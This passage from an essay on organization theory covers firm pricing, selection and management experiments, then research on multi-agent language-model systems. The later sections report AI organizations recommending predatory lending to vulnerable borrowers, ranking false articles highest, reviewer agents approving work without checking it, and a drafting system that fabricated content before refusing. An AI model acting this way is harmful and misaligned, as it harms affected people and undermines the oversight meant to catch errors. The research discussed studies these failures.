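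Gary Becker's 1962 article, from which Simon took his point about demand curves, made a weaker claim that is easier to defend. Suppose many towns each have one firm that can sell q units at a price of 100 − q dollars, and each unit costs $20 to make. A firm avoids a loss at any output up to 80 units. If the firms choose at random within that range, they will produce 40 units on average, the same as a profit maximizer. If the cost rises to $40, the range shrinks to 60 units and the average falls to 30, which again matches a maximizer's output. But at the original cost the random firms earn about $1,067 on average, a third less than the $1,600 a maximizer would earn. The exact match in output depends on the straight-line demand curve, but average output would fall as cost rises even without it.

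Sidney Winter objected in 1964 that selection needs something like heredity. For selection to work, firms that make large profits have to keep doing what made them profitable, and they have to grow. If Becker's random firms choose a new output every year, last year's winners are no more likely than the others to choose well this year. Routines can supply heredity, which is one reason Nelson and Winter later put them at the centre of their theory.

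Selection also takes time. Suppose well-run firms grow by 5% a year and the others by 3%. If the well-run firms start with 1% of the industry, they would need about 240 years to reach half of it. By then, the best way to run a firm will probably have changed. And competition can only favour methods that some firm has already tried.

### Three departments and a ticket price

Airlines are a hard test for critics of the maximizing firm because economists have described their pricing systems as the most sophisticated of any industry. In *Organizational Structure and Pricing*, Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues (2024) studied the internal data and pricing code of a large US airline and concluded that a single decision maker is a poor model of how the airline sets prices. The figures below come from their January 2023 draft, which covers almost 300,000 flights on 470 domestic routes over two years.

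Nobody at the airline chooses the price of a ticket. The network planning department decides where to fly and how many seats to offer. The pricing department draws up a list of possible fares for each route and date, with rules such as a booking deadline. The revenue management department forecasts how many people will buy at each price. A computer program then combines these inputs and calculates how many seats to sell at each fare.

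The program is based on a heuristic called EMSRb, short for "expected marginal seat revenue". It extends a rule that Ken Littlewood of the British airline BOAC published in 1972. Suppose leisure travellers book first and pay $120, while business travellers book later and pay $300. The airline should hold back seats for business travellers until

chance of selling one more seat at $300 = 120/300 = 40%

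If any number of business travellers from 1 to 50 is equally likely, there is a 42% chance that at least 30 will turn up. Holding back a 30th seat is therefore worth $126 on average, slightly more than selling it now for $120. Holding back a 31st is worth exactly $120 on average, so the airline gains nothing by doing so. On a plane with 100 seats, it should sell up to 70 cheap tickets.

Littlewood's rule gives the best answer if there are only two fares and the two groups arrive one after the other. With more fares, EMSRb goes through them from lowest to highest and, for each one, groups all the higher fares together. If the forecast is for 10 passengers at $300 and 30 at $200, the program treats them as 40 passengers who pay the average, $225. It then uses Littlewood's rule to decide how many seats to hold back from people who would pay $100. This is fast enough to price hundreds of thousands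 of flights a day.

The program is fast because it leaves things out. It prices every flight separately, so it ignores that a passenger who finds the morning flight too expensive may take the same airline's afternoon flight. It also ignores competitors' prices, and it treats all future sales as happening at once, although the airline will run the program again the next day. These simplifications tend to make the program undervalue seats and price them too low, but the code had hardly changed in 25 years.

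### Why the forecasts are too high

EMSRb works particularly badly when a plane has plenty of empty seats. Suppose 40 people would fly at $100 and 30 of them would still fly at $150. The airline would earn $4,000 at the lower fare and $4,500 at the higher one. But the program offers the lowest fare, because a cheap ticket doesn't take a seat from anyone on a half-empty plane.

The menu of fares usually includes one that is too low. Hortaçsu and colleagues checked the lowest fares against the revenue management department's own demand models and found that a higher price would have brought in more revenue in 98% of cases. The pricing department doesn't use these models when it chooses fares.

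Revenue management can't change the menu or rewrite the program, but it controls the forecasts, and its analysts deliberately inflate them. In the example with two fares, suppose they raise the maximum number of business travellers in the forecast from 50 to 60. The program will then hold back 36 seats instead of 30, so the cheap tickets will sell out sooner. The airline's forecasts exceeded actual sales by 15% on average, and by nearly 25% about three months before departure. With the inflated forecasts, prices were still too low on 38% of flights according to the internal models, compared with 98% if the airline had always offered the lowest fare.

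The analysts use their forecasts to correct an error that they have no authority to fix directly, though an outsider who saw only the forecasts might think they were incompetent or trying to look important. Cyert and March expected departments to bias information when their goals conflict, but here the departments seem to want the same thing. Hortaçsu and colleagues found nothing in the airline's performance measures that would give the departments conflicting goals.

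### Fixing one department at a time

In a simulation of 39 routes by Hortaçsu and colleagues, revenue fell by 5% when the pricing department deleted every fare that the demand models showed to be too low. The models are wrong, partly because they ignore competing flights, and the inflated forecasts had already pushed prices up. Deleting the low fares as well drove away almost a quarter of the passengers.

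Honest forecasts would also have reduced revenue if nothing else changed, because they would no longer have compensated for the program's errors. Inflating the forecasts by more than another 50% would have raised revenue by less than 1%. The researchers therefore describe the departments as doing the best they could given each other's choices. In an early draft of *Organizational Structure and Pricing*, however, they wrote that the teams did not optimally account for each other's biases.

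The simulations don't fully settle which description is right, because they covered only one change to the menus and one way of scaling the forecasts. A different change to the menus might raise profits. *Managing Airfares Under Competition* reports a field experiment in which an airline redesigned its fare menus for 5,000 itineraries to reflect differences in quality between itself and its competitors, and found the new prices more profitable. That redesign based the menus on better information, whereas deleting low fares matched them to a faulty model.

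Hortaçsu and colleagues also simulated what a single decision maker would do with unbiased forecasts, taking into account other flights and its own future price changes. They could do this only for routes with at most two flights a day. The table compares both simulations with the airline's current practice:

| | Pricing department deletes low fares | Single profit maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −5% | +14% |
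| Tickets sold | −24% | −2% |
| Leisure travellers' surplus | −40% | +8% |
| Business travellers' surplus | −1% | −23% |
| Total welfare | −5% | −6% |

An airline that acted as a single maximizer would charge less to people who book early and more to those who book late. It would earn more, but total welfare (travellers' consumer surplus plus the airline's revenue) would fall, because business travellers would lose more than the airline and leisure travellers together would gain.

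The researchers suggest that the lost revenue gives a lower limit for what it would cost the airline to change its methods. This assumes that the airline would have changed if doing so were profitable, which is the point in question. Still, the ideal is clearly hard to reach. Even on the smallest flights, choosing fares and seat allocations together means comparing more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. Olivia Natan, one of the researchers, says in *Researchers peer into the black box of airline pricing* (Walsh, 2023) that their solution could not be implemented in practice.

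Assuming that a firm is a single maximizer can also mislead economists about its customers. A maximizer would never set a price so low that raising it would increase revenue. An economist who assumes that the airline maximizes must therefore explain its low fares by supposing that passengers are very sensitive to price. Hortaçsu and colleagues estimated a demand elasticity of about 4 with this assumption and about 1 without it.

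Winter's objection helps to explain why competition hasn't removed these methods. Job advertisements show that all major US airlines divide pricing between the same departments, as do hotels, cruise lines and car rental companies, so there is no better-organized rival to take their customers.

### One price for every town

Supermarkets have an easier pricing problem, because they don't have to fill a fixed number of seats by a deadline. But DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019) found in *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains* that most American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same price for a product in all their stores, even though customers and competition vary widely from store to store. They estimated that this costs the median chain $16 million in profit a year.

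Suppose a chain pays $2 for a product that it sells in two towns. At a price of p dollars, customers buy 100 − 10p units in the rich town and 120 − 20p in the poor one. The most profitable prices are $6 in the rich town and $4 in the poor one, for a total profit of $240. The most profitable single price is about $4.67, which earns about $213. Like a single hurdle rate, a single price applies one number to cases that differ, even though it looks consistent. At $4.67, the chain would gain by raising its price in the rich town and lowering it in the poor one.

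The uniformity is only within chains. *Prices and Promotions in U.S. Retail Markets* (Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Lin, 2019) found that prices for the same product vary a lot even within a local area. DellaVigna and Gentzkow also found that differences in average prices between chains are roughly what profit maximization would predict. A chain with richer customers charges more overall, even if it doesn't charge more in its richest town.

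They think chains set uniform prices mainly because of managerial inertia and concern about the chain's image. If customers would resent paying more than people in the next town, a uniform price may be worth some lost sales. It may also prevent price wars, because a chain with one national price can't easily undercut a rival in a single town. The $16 million figure is therefore better evidence that chains ignore local demand than that they lose exactly that amount.

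### Bidding for electricity

In most industries, researchers have to guess a firm's costs before they can say what it should have done. Electricity is an exception, because engineers know how much fuel each power station burns. *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions* (Hortaçsu and Puller, 2008) uses such data to calculate what each generating firm in Texas should have bid in the auctions that match last-minute supply and demand.

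For each hour, a firm states how much it would raise or lower its output at each price. The grid operator finds the price at which supply meets demand, and everyone trades at that price. A firm that expects to sell should ask for somewhat more than its costs, but it will sell little if it asks for too much. Hortaçsu and Puller scored each firm 0% if it earned no more than it would have by staying out of the auction, and 100% if it earned as much as it could have with perfect hindsight.

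| Firm | Most it could have earned per hour | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reliant | $4,333 | 79% |
| TXU | $3,159 | 39% |
| Guadalupe | $2,380 | 6% |
| Calpine | $2,214 | 37% |
| City of Bryan | $488 | 45% |
| Brownsville | $343 | 50% |

Most of the low scorers asked for such high prices to increase output, and offered so little to reduce it, that the operator rarely called on them. Lack of information can't explain this, because a firm that assumed its rivals would repeat their bids from three days earlier could have earned about 99% of what was possible.

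Hortaçsu and Puller conclude that large firms came closer to the best bids because a good trading operation has a fixed cost, which is worth paying only when enough money is at stake. Traders they interviewed agreed. But Brownsville and Bryan, two small municipal utilities, beat TXU, one of the two largest firms. Guadalupe missed about $2,240 per evening in the one hour that the researchers studied, or more than $400,000 over 190 weekday evenings a year. The fixed cost explains its bids only if a good trading operation would have cost more than that. Only 2 to 5% of the state's electricity went through these auctions, though, so a firm with a low score may have concentrated on its private contracts and done well there.

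Sioshansi and Oren also found that firms in Texas, apart from the largest generators, made offers far from the best ones. In *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019) explained the differences with a model in which some firms think more steps ahead about their rivals than others, like players in the beauty contest. They found that these departures raise the cost of producing electricity, since a cheap power station may stand idle while a more expensive one runs. In the 2008 study, the small firms' bids wasted more than the large firms' use of market power did.

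Firms do learn, though not always quickly. The small Texan firms improved by about 10% a year. Kasberger and Woodward (2025) report that Ulrich Doraszelski and colleagues found that standard theory could explain the bidding in a British electricity market three to four years after deregulation.

### Textile mills and footballs

In a field experiment, researchers can test directly whether a firm is missing an opportunity by offering it one and seeing what happens. Nicholas Bloom and four colleagues reported in 2013 on an experiment with large textile firms near Mumbai, whose factories had piles of unsorted yarn and kept few records of why machines broke down. The researchers paid for consultants to spend a month diagnosing problems at each plant in the experiment. At a randomly chosen group of plants, the consultants then stayed four more months to help introduce 38 standard practices, such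 as regular maintenance and recording defects.

Productivity at these plants rose 17% in the first year compared with the others. Bloom and his colleagues had no reliable profit figures but estimated a gain of about $300,000 a year per plant, while the consulting would have cost about $250,000 at market prices. The owners either had not heard of the practices or had doubted they would pay.

Competition had not driven out the badly run mills, partly because tariffs kept out foreign cloth. Well-run mills also didn't expand much, because owners trusted only close relatives to manage a plant, so family size limited how many plants they could run. Winter worried about this case, in which better methods don't spread because the firms that use them don't grow. When the researchers returned about eight years later, the plants had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted, though they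 were still better managed than the comparison group.

The mills' owners mainly lacked knowledge, but in 2017 David Atkin and four colleagues described firms whose workers had a reason to keep the owner ignorant. The researchers had invented a die that wasted less artificial leather when cutting the five-sided panels of footballs. They gave it to randomly chosen manufacturers in Sialkot, Pakistan. Nearly all of these firms could have saved money with the die, but after 15 months very few were using it.

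The workers who cut the panels earned a fixed amount per piece, and the new die slowed them down at first. Suppose the die costs a cutter $1 a day in lost earnings and saves his employer $5 in material. Both would be better off if the employer used the die and paid the cutter $2 more. But under the existing contract the cutter only loses, so he may tell the owner that the die doesn't work. In a second experiment, the researchers offered one cutter and one printer in some of the firms about a month's wages if they could show the owner that they could use the new technology. Adoption then rose significantly.

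The bonus was small compared with what the firms stood to save, so a profit-maximizing owner who understood the problem would have paid it. But an owner who relied on his cutters' opinion might still have been maximizing profit, given what they had told him.

### Can the accounts settle it?

Hal Varian developed a test of profit maximization in 1984 that needs only a record of what a firm bought and sold and at what prices. It extends the revealed-preference method to production. If the firm takes prices as given and its technology doesn't change, then for every pair of years it must satisfy

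profit from this year's plan at this year's prices ≥ profit from the other year's plan at this year's prices

Suppose a bakery sells bread at $4 a loaf. In the first year it pays $20 an hour for labour and makes 100 loaves a day with 10 hours of work, for a profit of $200. In the second year the wage rises to $30, but the bakery uses more labour, making 128 loaves a day with 14 hours of work, for a profit of $92. It fails the test in both years, because the second plan would have earned $232 in the first year and the first plan would have earned $100 in the second.

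The owner could reply that in the first year she didn't yet know how to make 128 loaves in 14 hours. That excuses the first failure but not the second, unless by the second year she had forgotten how to make 100 loaves in 10 hours. But if the true figure in the second year was 13.7 hours and someone rounded it up to 14, an error of about 2%, then the bakery earned $101 and passes the test.

Allen Featherstone and two colleagues applied tests of this kind to 289 Kansas farms in 1995 and found that the farms did not strictly maximize profit or minimize cost. But a farmer who plants the same crop in the same way two years in a row will fail the test if hail destroys half of the second crop, even though she couldn't have foreseen it. Researchers can allow for weather, errors and technical progress, but with enough allowances almost any record will pass.

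Passing the test is weak evidence that a firm maximizes profit, because the test compares the firm only with its own past. A football maker that wastes the same amount of leather every year can pass, since its accounts don't include the die that would waste less. A firm can also fail while acting coherently, for example if its managers consistently maximize sales, as in Baumol's model.

### Where firms come close

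Reliant probably came closest to the textbook firm because it had thousands of dollars an hour at stake, made the same kind of decision every day and could soon compare its bids with the market price. Large stakes and plenty of data aren't enough without the right kind of feedback. The airline has far more data than Reliant, but when it sells a ticket for $100 it doesn't find out whether the passenger would have paid $150. A mill owner who has never recorded defects can't see how much they cost him.

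Competition does most to make firms maximize when a rival already does better and can grow at their expense. It also acts on a firm's total profit, so a firm that does most things well can do others badly for years. A power company can survive on its private contracts while it bids poorly in the auctions, and a supermarket chain with the right average price can survive while charging the wrong price in most of its towns. The model of a maximizing firm is therefore a better guide to how one chain's prices compare with another's than to how a chain sets prices in its own stores.

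## What happens when language models are organized like a firm?

Researchers can't rerun a supermarket chain's year with the same staff and a different organization chart, but they can do something close to it with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They start several copies of a model and give each one a role, such as project manager or cost analyst, in a written instruction called a prompt. A copy with a role is called an agent, and an AI organization is a group of agents with different roles that communicate and work towards a common goal. The agents send each other messages, follow set procedures and review each other's work. MetaGPT (2023), an early system of this kind, used prompts that included a software company's standard operating procedures. In Simon's terms, the prompts and messages supply each agent's decision premises.

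The same model can also do the whole job alone, so researchers can compare an organization with one of its own members.

### A consultancy and a software team

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, using 12 tasks where the most profitable solution conflicts with ethical rules. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main results are for its model Claude Opus 4.1.

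Ten of the tasks were requests to a consultancy, based on cases in which US regulators had taken action against companies. In one, a bank wanted to make its lending 25% more profitable and mentioned that its best customers were often poor or minority households that kept refinancing their loans. In the AI organization, managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. The single agent got the same request and a list of the roles, and had to simulate the discussion before writing its report.

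In the other two tasks, a project manager divided a programming job among coders, who approved each other's work. One program had to choose the 50 news articles that would get the most views, from a collection in which false stories tended to get more views. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending them home.

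Each solution got a business score and an ethics score, both from 0 to 1. For the proposals, other language models did the grading, and the ethics score measured how well a proposal followed principles from Anthropic's published specification for Claude's behaviour. For the software, the researchers ran the programs and counted views, costs, false articles and missed sepsis cases. The table shows the organization's average score minus the single agent's, for Opus 4.1 and the newer Opus 4.5:

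| Setting | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News articles | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

With Opus 4.1, the organizations did better on business but followed the specification less closely in all three settings. In one run of the bank task, the single agent refused to target vulnerable customers and proposed financial education instead. It scored 2 out of 7 for business and 7 out of 7 for ethics. An organization recommended targeting areas with household incomes below $45,000, offering loans that customers would refinance every 18 months, and preparing paperwork to defend the plan to regulators. It scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

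Human raters, like the grading models, gave the organizations lower ethics scores than the single agents, averaging 0.38 against 0.72 across 74 proposals. They did not know which system had written each proposal. Only one person rated each proposal, and the raters were not experts in ethics. Single agents refused requests more often, but this explains only about a fifth of the gap in the grading models' scores.

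The consultancy's business scores are harder to trust. Under the grading instructions, a proposal loses points for switching to a more "ethical problem", so an agent that replaces the bank's plan with a more ethical one gets a lower business score. Nobody carried out the proposals, and the organization's plan might not have been good business, since the bank task is based on Countrywide Financial, which paid $335 million to settle claims of discriminatory lending. The software scores are more reliable, and the organizations' advantage was much smaller on those tasks.

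Shen and colleagues also don't compare organizations and single agents using the same amount of computation, though they did allow the single coding agent extra rounds. Some of the organizations' advantage may therefore come from doing more work. The extra work could also explain part of their lower ethics scores. In the sepsis task, the organizations tried a wider range of methods, and a single agent that searched for longer might have found the cheaper, riskier ones too.

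### How the constraint got lost

The researchers read transcripts to see what had gone wrong and found two main patterns. First, when a manager splits up a task, a constraint that applies to the whole task may not appear in any of the parts. Second, in the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents that only had to search the web or project revenue did not.

The news task provides a clear example. One agent wrote documentation that said the program should minimize misinformation. Another wrote the code, which ranked articles by

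0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

A single agent doing the same task ranked them by

engagement × (1 − 0.7 × misinformation risk)

Suppose two articles both have an engagement score of 1, and the program has a confidence of 0.8 in each. One is probably false, with a misinformation score of 0.9, and the other is probably true, with a score of 0.1. The organization's formula gives the probably false article 0.87 and the other 0.31, while the single agent's formula gives them 0.37 and 0.93. In the final lists, 88% of the organization's articles were false, compared with 20% of the single agent's, so neither met the client's requirement of less than 5% misinformation. The organization's list got 4.1 million views and the single agent's got 2.7 million.

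The organization's formula may have been a mistake. Its documentation also describes a system for detecting misinformation, where listing the worst articles first would make sense. Whatever the cause, nobody noticed that the documentation and the code ranked the same outcomes in opposite ways.

In the other pattern, agents saw a problem but failed to stop it. In the consultancy, agents busy with their own subtasks ignored emails about ethical concerns, then stopped emailing the agents that had sent them. As a result, the final proposal drew mostly on agents that had kept working on the plan. In one run of the news task, a coder proposed a strategy that maximized misinformation, and the reviewer approved it even though the reviewer's own algorithm was more balanced. Reviewers mostly ran the existing tests and approved the work, just as a surgical team can tick every box on a checklist without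 doing the checks.

Both explanations are plausible, but they come from reading transcripts. A more direct test would be to copy the ethical constraint into every subtask and see whether the gap closes. The paper's introduction says that simple forms of review did not close it, but the paper gives no results for them.

### Other models and other organization charts

With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly disappeared in the consultancy and the sepsis task. Most of the organizations' business advantage disappeared too, which suggests that it had come largely from behaving less ethically. In the news task, both the organization and the single agent became more careful, but the gap between them stayed the same. Opus 4.5 dates from November 2025, so later models may behave differently.

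The gap was also mostly absent in the two OpenAI models that Shen and colleagues tested. GPT-4.1 got low ethics scores whether it worked alone or in an organization. GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, so its organizations did worse at business than single agents. Because Claude's specification is an odd standard for another company's models, the researchers also graded them against OpenAI's own specification, and again found a gap in only some of the scenarios.

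The organization chart made little difference to the business and ethics scores of 90 generated consultancies, each with 3 to 16 agents. Some were hierarchical, some flat and some randomly connected, and the hierarchies scored slightly lower on both. The number of agents prompted to ignore ethics mattered more. For every consultancy that mixed such agents with ordinary ones, there was another with a single kind of agent that did at least as well on both scores and better on one of them.

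### Giving reviewers a veto

Other researchers argue that the right structure can make unreliable agents reliable. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) gives the example of a system for writing documents. One agent, the Composer, writes a draft, which has to satisfy two reviewers. The Corroborator checks the draft's claims against the sources, and the Critic judges its argument without seeing them. The software gives the Critic no access to the sources, whereas a human reviewer could break a promise not to look at them.

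Across 474 tasks, the Corroborator classified 52% of the documents it reviewed as fabricated. Quality scores rose by an average of 79% between the first draft and the accepted one, over about four rounds. When the system got a task that was impossible without making things up, it first tried to make them up, but after five rounds it refused and suggested alternatives.

Waites acknowledges that these are not controlled experiments. They don't compare the system with a version that lacks separate reviewers, so we can't tell how much the structure contributed. Some improvement is also built in, because the system keeps revising a draft until the reviewers accept it.

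The system also drafted the paper about itself, under Waites's direction, so the paper's conclusions deserve extra caution. Checking a draft against its sources also can't catch mistakes in the sources themselves. For example, the paper repeats Simon's figure of 4,000 from the story of the two watchmakers, which is about twice the correct figure.

In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) describe a financial analysis system that their own company built. A planner writes down what counts as success before the work starts, other agents do the work, and critics can veto the result. The critics run on models from different developers than the agents they review, in the hope that the two groups will make different mistakes.

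In 522 sessions with users, the critics accepted the first attempt 130 times and sent work back in the other 392, or 75%. Users rejected the final result in 41 sessions, or 7.9%. The researchers describe this as a reduction in the error rate, but both figures count objections rather than errors. The researchers admit that they can't tell how often the critics rejected good work, and a wrong number that no user noticed counts as a success.

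They compared the team with a single agent only once, on a task that involved matching nine invoices to a company's expense records. The team got it right in 18 of 20 trials and the single agent in 6 of 10. This is encouraging but far from conclusive, because if chance alone decided which trials succeeded, the single agent would do this badly or worse about 8% of the time. The team also took 4.2 minutes, while the single agent took one or two. Still, running the single agent three times and taking the majority answer probably wouldn't have closed the gap in accuracy, since that would be only slightly more reliable than a single attempt.

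The researchers also asked the single agent to check its own answer in five trials where that answer was already right, and in three it switched to a wrong one. They concluded that self-checking reduces accuracy, but the trials included no wrong answers for it to correct.

Neither system contradicts the results of Shen and colleagues. In both, reviewers look for specific problems, such as a missing invoice number, and the work can't go ahead until they are satisfied. The software team in the news task had only a project manager and general coders, so no agent was assigned to count false articles. A reviewer with that job and a veto might have prevented the problem, but Shen and colleagues don't report testing one.

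### Is the team better than its best member?

In *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2026) varied the members of a team of models separately from the method for combining their work, such as voting, debating or dividing the task according to a plan. On five standard test sets, no method clearly beat the strongest single model. On school mathematics, for example, debate and planning each got 90% of the answers right, the same as the best model alone, while voting got 60%.

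As with human groups, the best member is a demanding standard, and which model was best depended on the type of problem. The study used only ten problems for each combination, and on two of the sets every method solved every problem, so those sets were too easy to distinguish the methods. Chen and colleagues also didn't equalize the amount of computation, but a team makes more model calls than one model answering alone, so equalizing it would probably not have made the teams look better.

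They also tried making different agents accountable for the result. The choice of agent mattered only when the method passed the final product through that agent, which fits Simon's view that authority depends on what people do and not on their titles. The best choice also differed between model families, so a design that works with one developer's models may have to change for another's.

In 2025, Mert Cemri and colleagues published a classification of how such teams fail. According to a summary by Vijayaraghavan and colleagues, it is based on more than 1,600 records of teams at work in seven systems and divides 14 kinds of failure into three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of the result. Shen and colleagues' reviewers, which approved work without checking it properly, would belong in the last group. The classification is useful to anyone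 repairing a team, but it doesn't show whether a single agent would have failed less often on the same tasks.

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Huang and colleagues put faulty agents into teams. Performance fell by 5.5% in a hierarchy, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in two other structures. So a hierarchy may help contain mistakes even if, as in the 90 consultancies, it doesn't make agents more ethical.

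### A year at a simulated company

Most of these tasks take minutes or hours, while a firm has to keep its plans consistent for years. In *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?*, Zhu, Yue and colleagues (2026) simulated a year at a software company with 15 agents acting as a boss, managers and workers in three departments. The company broke its yearly plan into quarterly, monthly and weekly ones. It stored the results of finished tasks for use in later ones, and managers revised their plans based on what had happened.

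Another model turned each plan into a checklist and estimated how much of it the company had completed. The same organization chart produced very different results depending on which model filled the roles. With the four stronger models, the company finished 71 to 82% of its monthly goals on time. It eventually finished 82 to 93% of its monthly goals and 92 to 99% of its weekly ones. A fifth model completed only 68% of its weekly goals and couldn't produce monthly plans clear enough to check, while a sixth couldn't produce usable plans at all. The weaker models also gave too much work to a few roles and left others nearly idle.

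The completion rates come from the company's own summaries of its work, and it had no real customers who could complain. The simulation shows that agents can carry a plan through a simulated year, but not that the plan was good. The researchers compared their system with others only on a single round of 26 tasks, where they mainly measured how much sensitive business information the agents' documents contained and how much it cost to produce. They didn't run a simpler design through the same simulated year, so it remains unclear how much of the company's consistency came from its structure.

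### Different words, similar content

Adding agents may also bring in fewer new ideas than it seems to. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let three copies of a model talk for 1,000 rounds without a topic, roles or a task. The copies kept using new words, but the meaning of what they said soon stopped drifting from where it had started. On a scale where 0 means the same meaning and 1 means roughly unrelated, the second half of a conversation was on average only 0.19 away from its first ten rounds. Online discussions between people, matched for topic and length, were more varied.

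The researchers tried 13 remedies, including different prompts, larger groups and a mixture of models from different developers. None reliably made the conversations more varied without making them incoherent. Choosing words more randomly greatly increased two models' vocabularies, but the range of meanings shrank. A model that talked only to itself levelled off in much the same way, so the cause is probably not the organization.

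Models that drift towards similar content in a conversation with no set topic don't necessarily miss the same bug in a code review. But since mixing models from different developers didn't reliably make these conversations more varied, designers who use another company's model as a critic should test whether its mistakes differ from those of the model it reviews.

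## How far does the comparison between firms and AI systems hold?

Inconsistent people can run a consistent firm if they follow the right procedures. A system of language models might therefore act coherently even when each model gives different answers on different days. Even if such a system is possible, it does not follow that we should expect AI systems to turn out that way.

A fixed decision rule can remove one source of inconsistency in an AI system. Suppose a company asks a model to judge safety projects, and the model approves a project on Monday and rejects it on Tuesday. The company could instead ask the model only to estimate costs and injuries prevented, and use ordinary code to approve every project that prevents an injury for less than $300,000. The code would apply the same threshold every time, but the model's estimates might still vary. If it estimated $250,000 per injury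 prevented on Monday and $350,000 on Tuesday, the decision would change. Averaging many estimates of each project would make such reversals rarer.

The stronger claim also requires that designers choose good procedures and that the models follow them. Firms often fail at this, as the airline's three pricing departments did. And procedures that work for people may not work for models.

### What scientists think of smart organizations

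In a 2023 blog post, the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein tested whether smarter entities seem more coherent. Four scientists he knew listed 60 entities: machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He didn't tell them his hypothesis.

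In every category, including organizations, the entities that seemed smarter to the first group seemed less coherent to the second. This seems to count against the idea that more capable organizations are more orderly. But Sohl-Dickstein also suggested that internal rules may let organizations direct many people toward a more coherent goal than people can achieve alone. If so, he wrote, AI researchers should perhaps study how many models can work together, instead of making each model more powerful.

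The survey is weak evidence for either idea. The six people who ranked coherence often disagreed, and the question they answered combined how well an entity's behaviour fits a single fixed utility function, how consistent its goals are, and how far it is from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". A university that teaches, does research and runs a hospital might rank low on the first measure and high on the last. Comparisons between organizations and people are even harder to interpret, because at least one person had no better way to compare them than to rank every organization as smarter than every individual. People may also call behaviour incoherent when they don't understand it, as Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged.

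He also pointed out that a less coherent entity can be more effective. He took an entity's effectiveness to be roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it uses coherently. By that measure, a workshop of 10 people who direct 90% of their effort at the same goal has an effectiveness of 9, while a company of 1,000 people who direct 40% has an effectiveness of 400.

For future research, he proposed measuring an organization's incoherence by the share of its money or staff time that doesn't serve its mission. This measure would catch some waste but miss the waste at plants A and B, where every dollar of the safety budget is spent on safety.

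### Measuring how models fail

Sohl-Dickstein and four colleagues later replaced opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks many times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter around that average. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by error. Suppose a delivery will take 10 days, and a model predicts 8 days half the time and 16 days the other half. Its average answer is 12, so its squared bias is 4. Its variance is 16, and its error is the sum of the two, 20, so its error-incoherence is 80%.

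Researchers tested models from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This could be because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were less consistent. Model size had mixed effects. In one family of models, the larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions, but not on the hardest.

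Hägele and colleagues took this as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. They imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a 2026 essay, objects that a high share of variance is not very informative when the total error is small. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent even though it is hardly ever wrong, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that they had overstated some of the implications. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead. *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* adds that the measure combines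 at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies, so a designer can't tell from the score alone which procedure would help.

The measure also differs from coherence as the term is used for firms. The job candidate in the dean's office would make the same three swaps every time, so her choices have no variance, but no ranking of the options is consistent with them.

The paper's result on averaging is more useful for the comparison with firms. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. If 16 copies of the delivery model made independent predictions, averaging them would cut the variance from 16 to 1. The error would fall from 20 to 5, and variance's share of it from 80% to 20%.

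This supports the weaker claim, because the 16 copies together are more consistent than any one of them. But most of the remaining error is the bias they share, so the system will reliably predict about 12 days when the right answer is 10. A system can therefore fail in mostly the same way every time, even if the model it uses fails mostly at random. Averaging also has to happen before the system acts, because 16 bank transfers can't be averaged once they have been sent.

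### How agents differ from employees

Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* that engineers should borrow from organization theory but adapt it to machines. Some differences between AI agents and employees make coherence easier to achieve, while others make it harder.

Copies of a model share the same biases, so averaging their forecasts doesn't remove them. Averaging can help with two employees if one overestimates delivery times by two days and the other underestimates them by two days. Using different models may not help much either, since Hägele and colleagues cite research suggesting that models' errors become more alike as the models get more capable. Copying doesn't make a system more accurate, but it does make it more coherent, because it is easier to treat similar cases alike. Two copies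 of a model with the same instructions will on average quote the same price for insuring the same house, while two underwriters may not.

Software can enforce rules that people might break, as when it withheld the sources from Waites's Critic. This favours coherence as long as the program has no gaps and its author thought of the right rule. Xian and colleagues warn that systems of agents are considerably easier to manipulate than a single model, partly because one faulty component can affect the rest.

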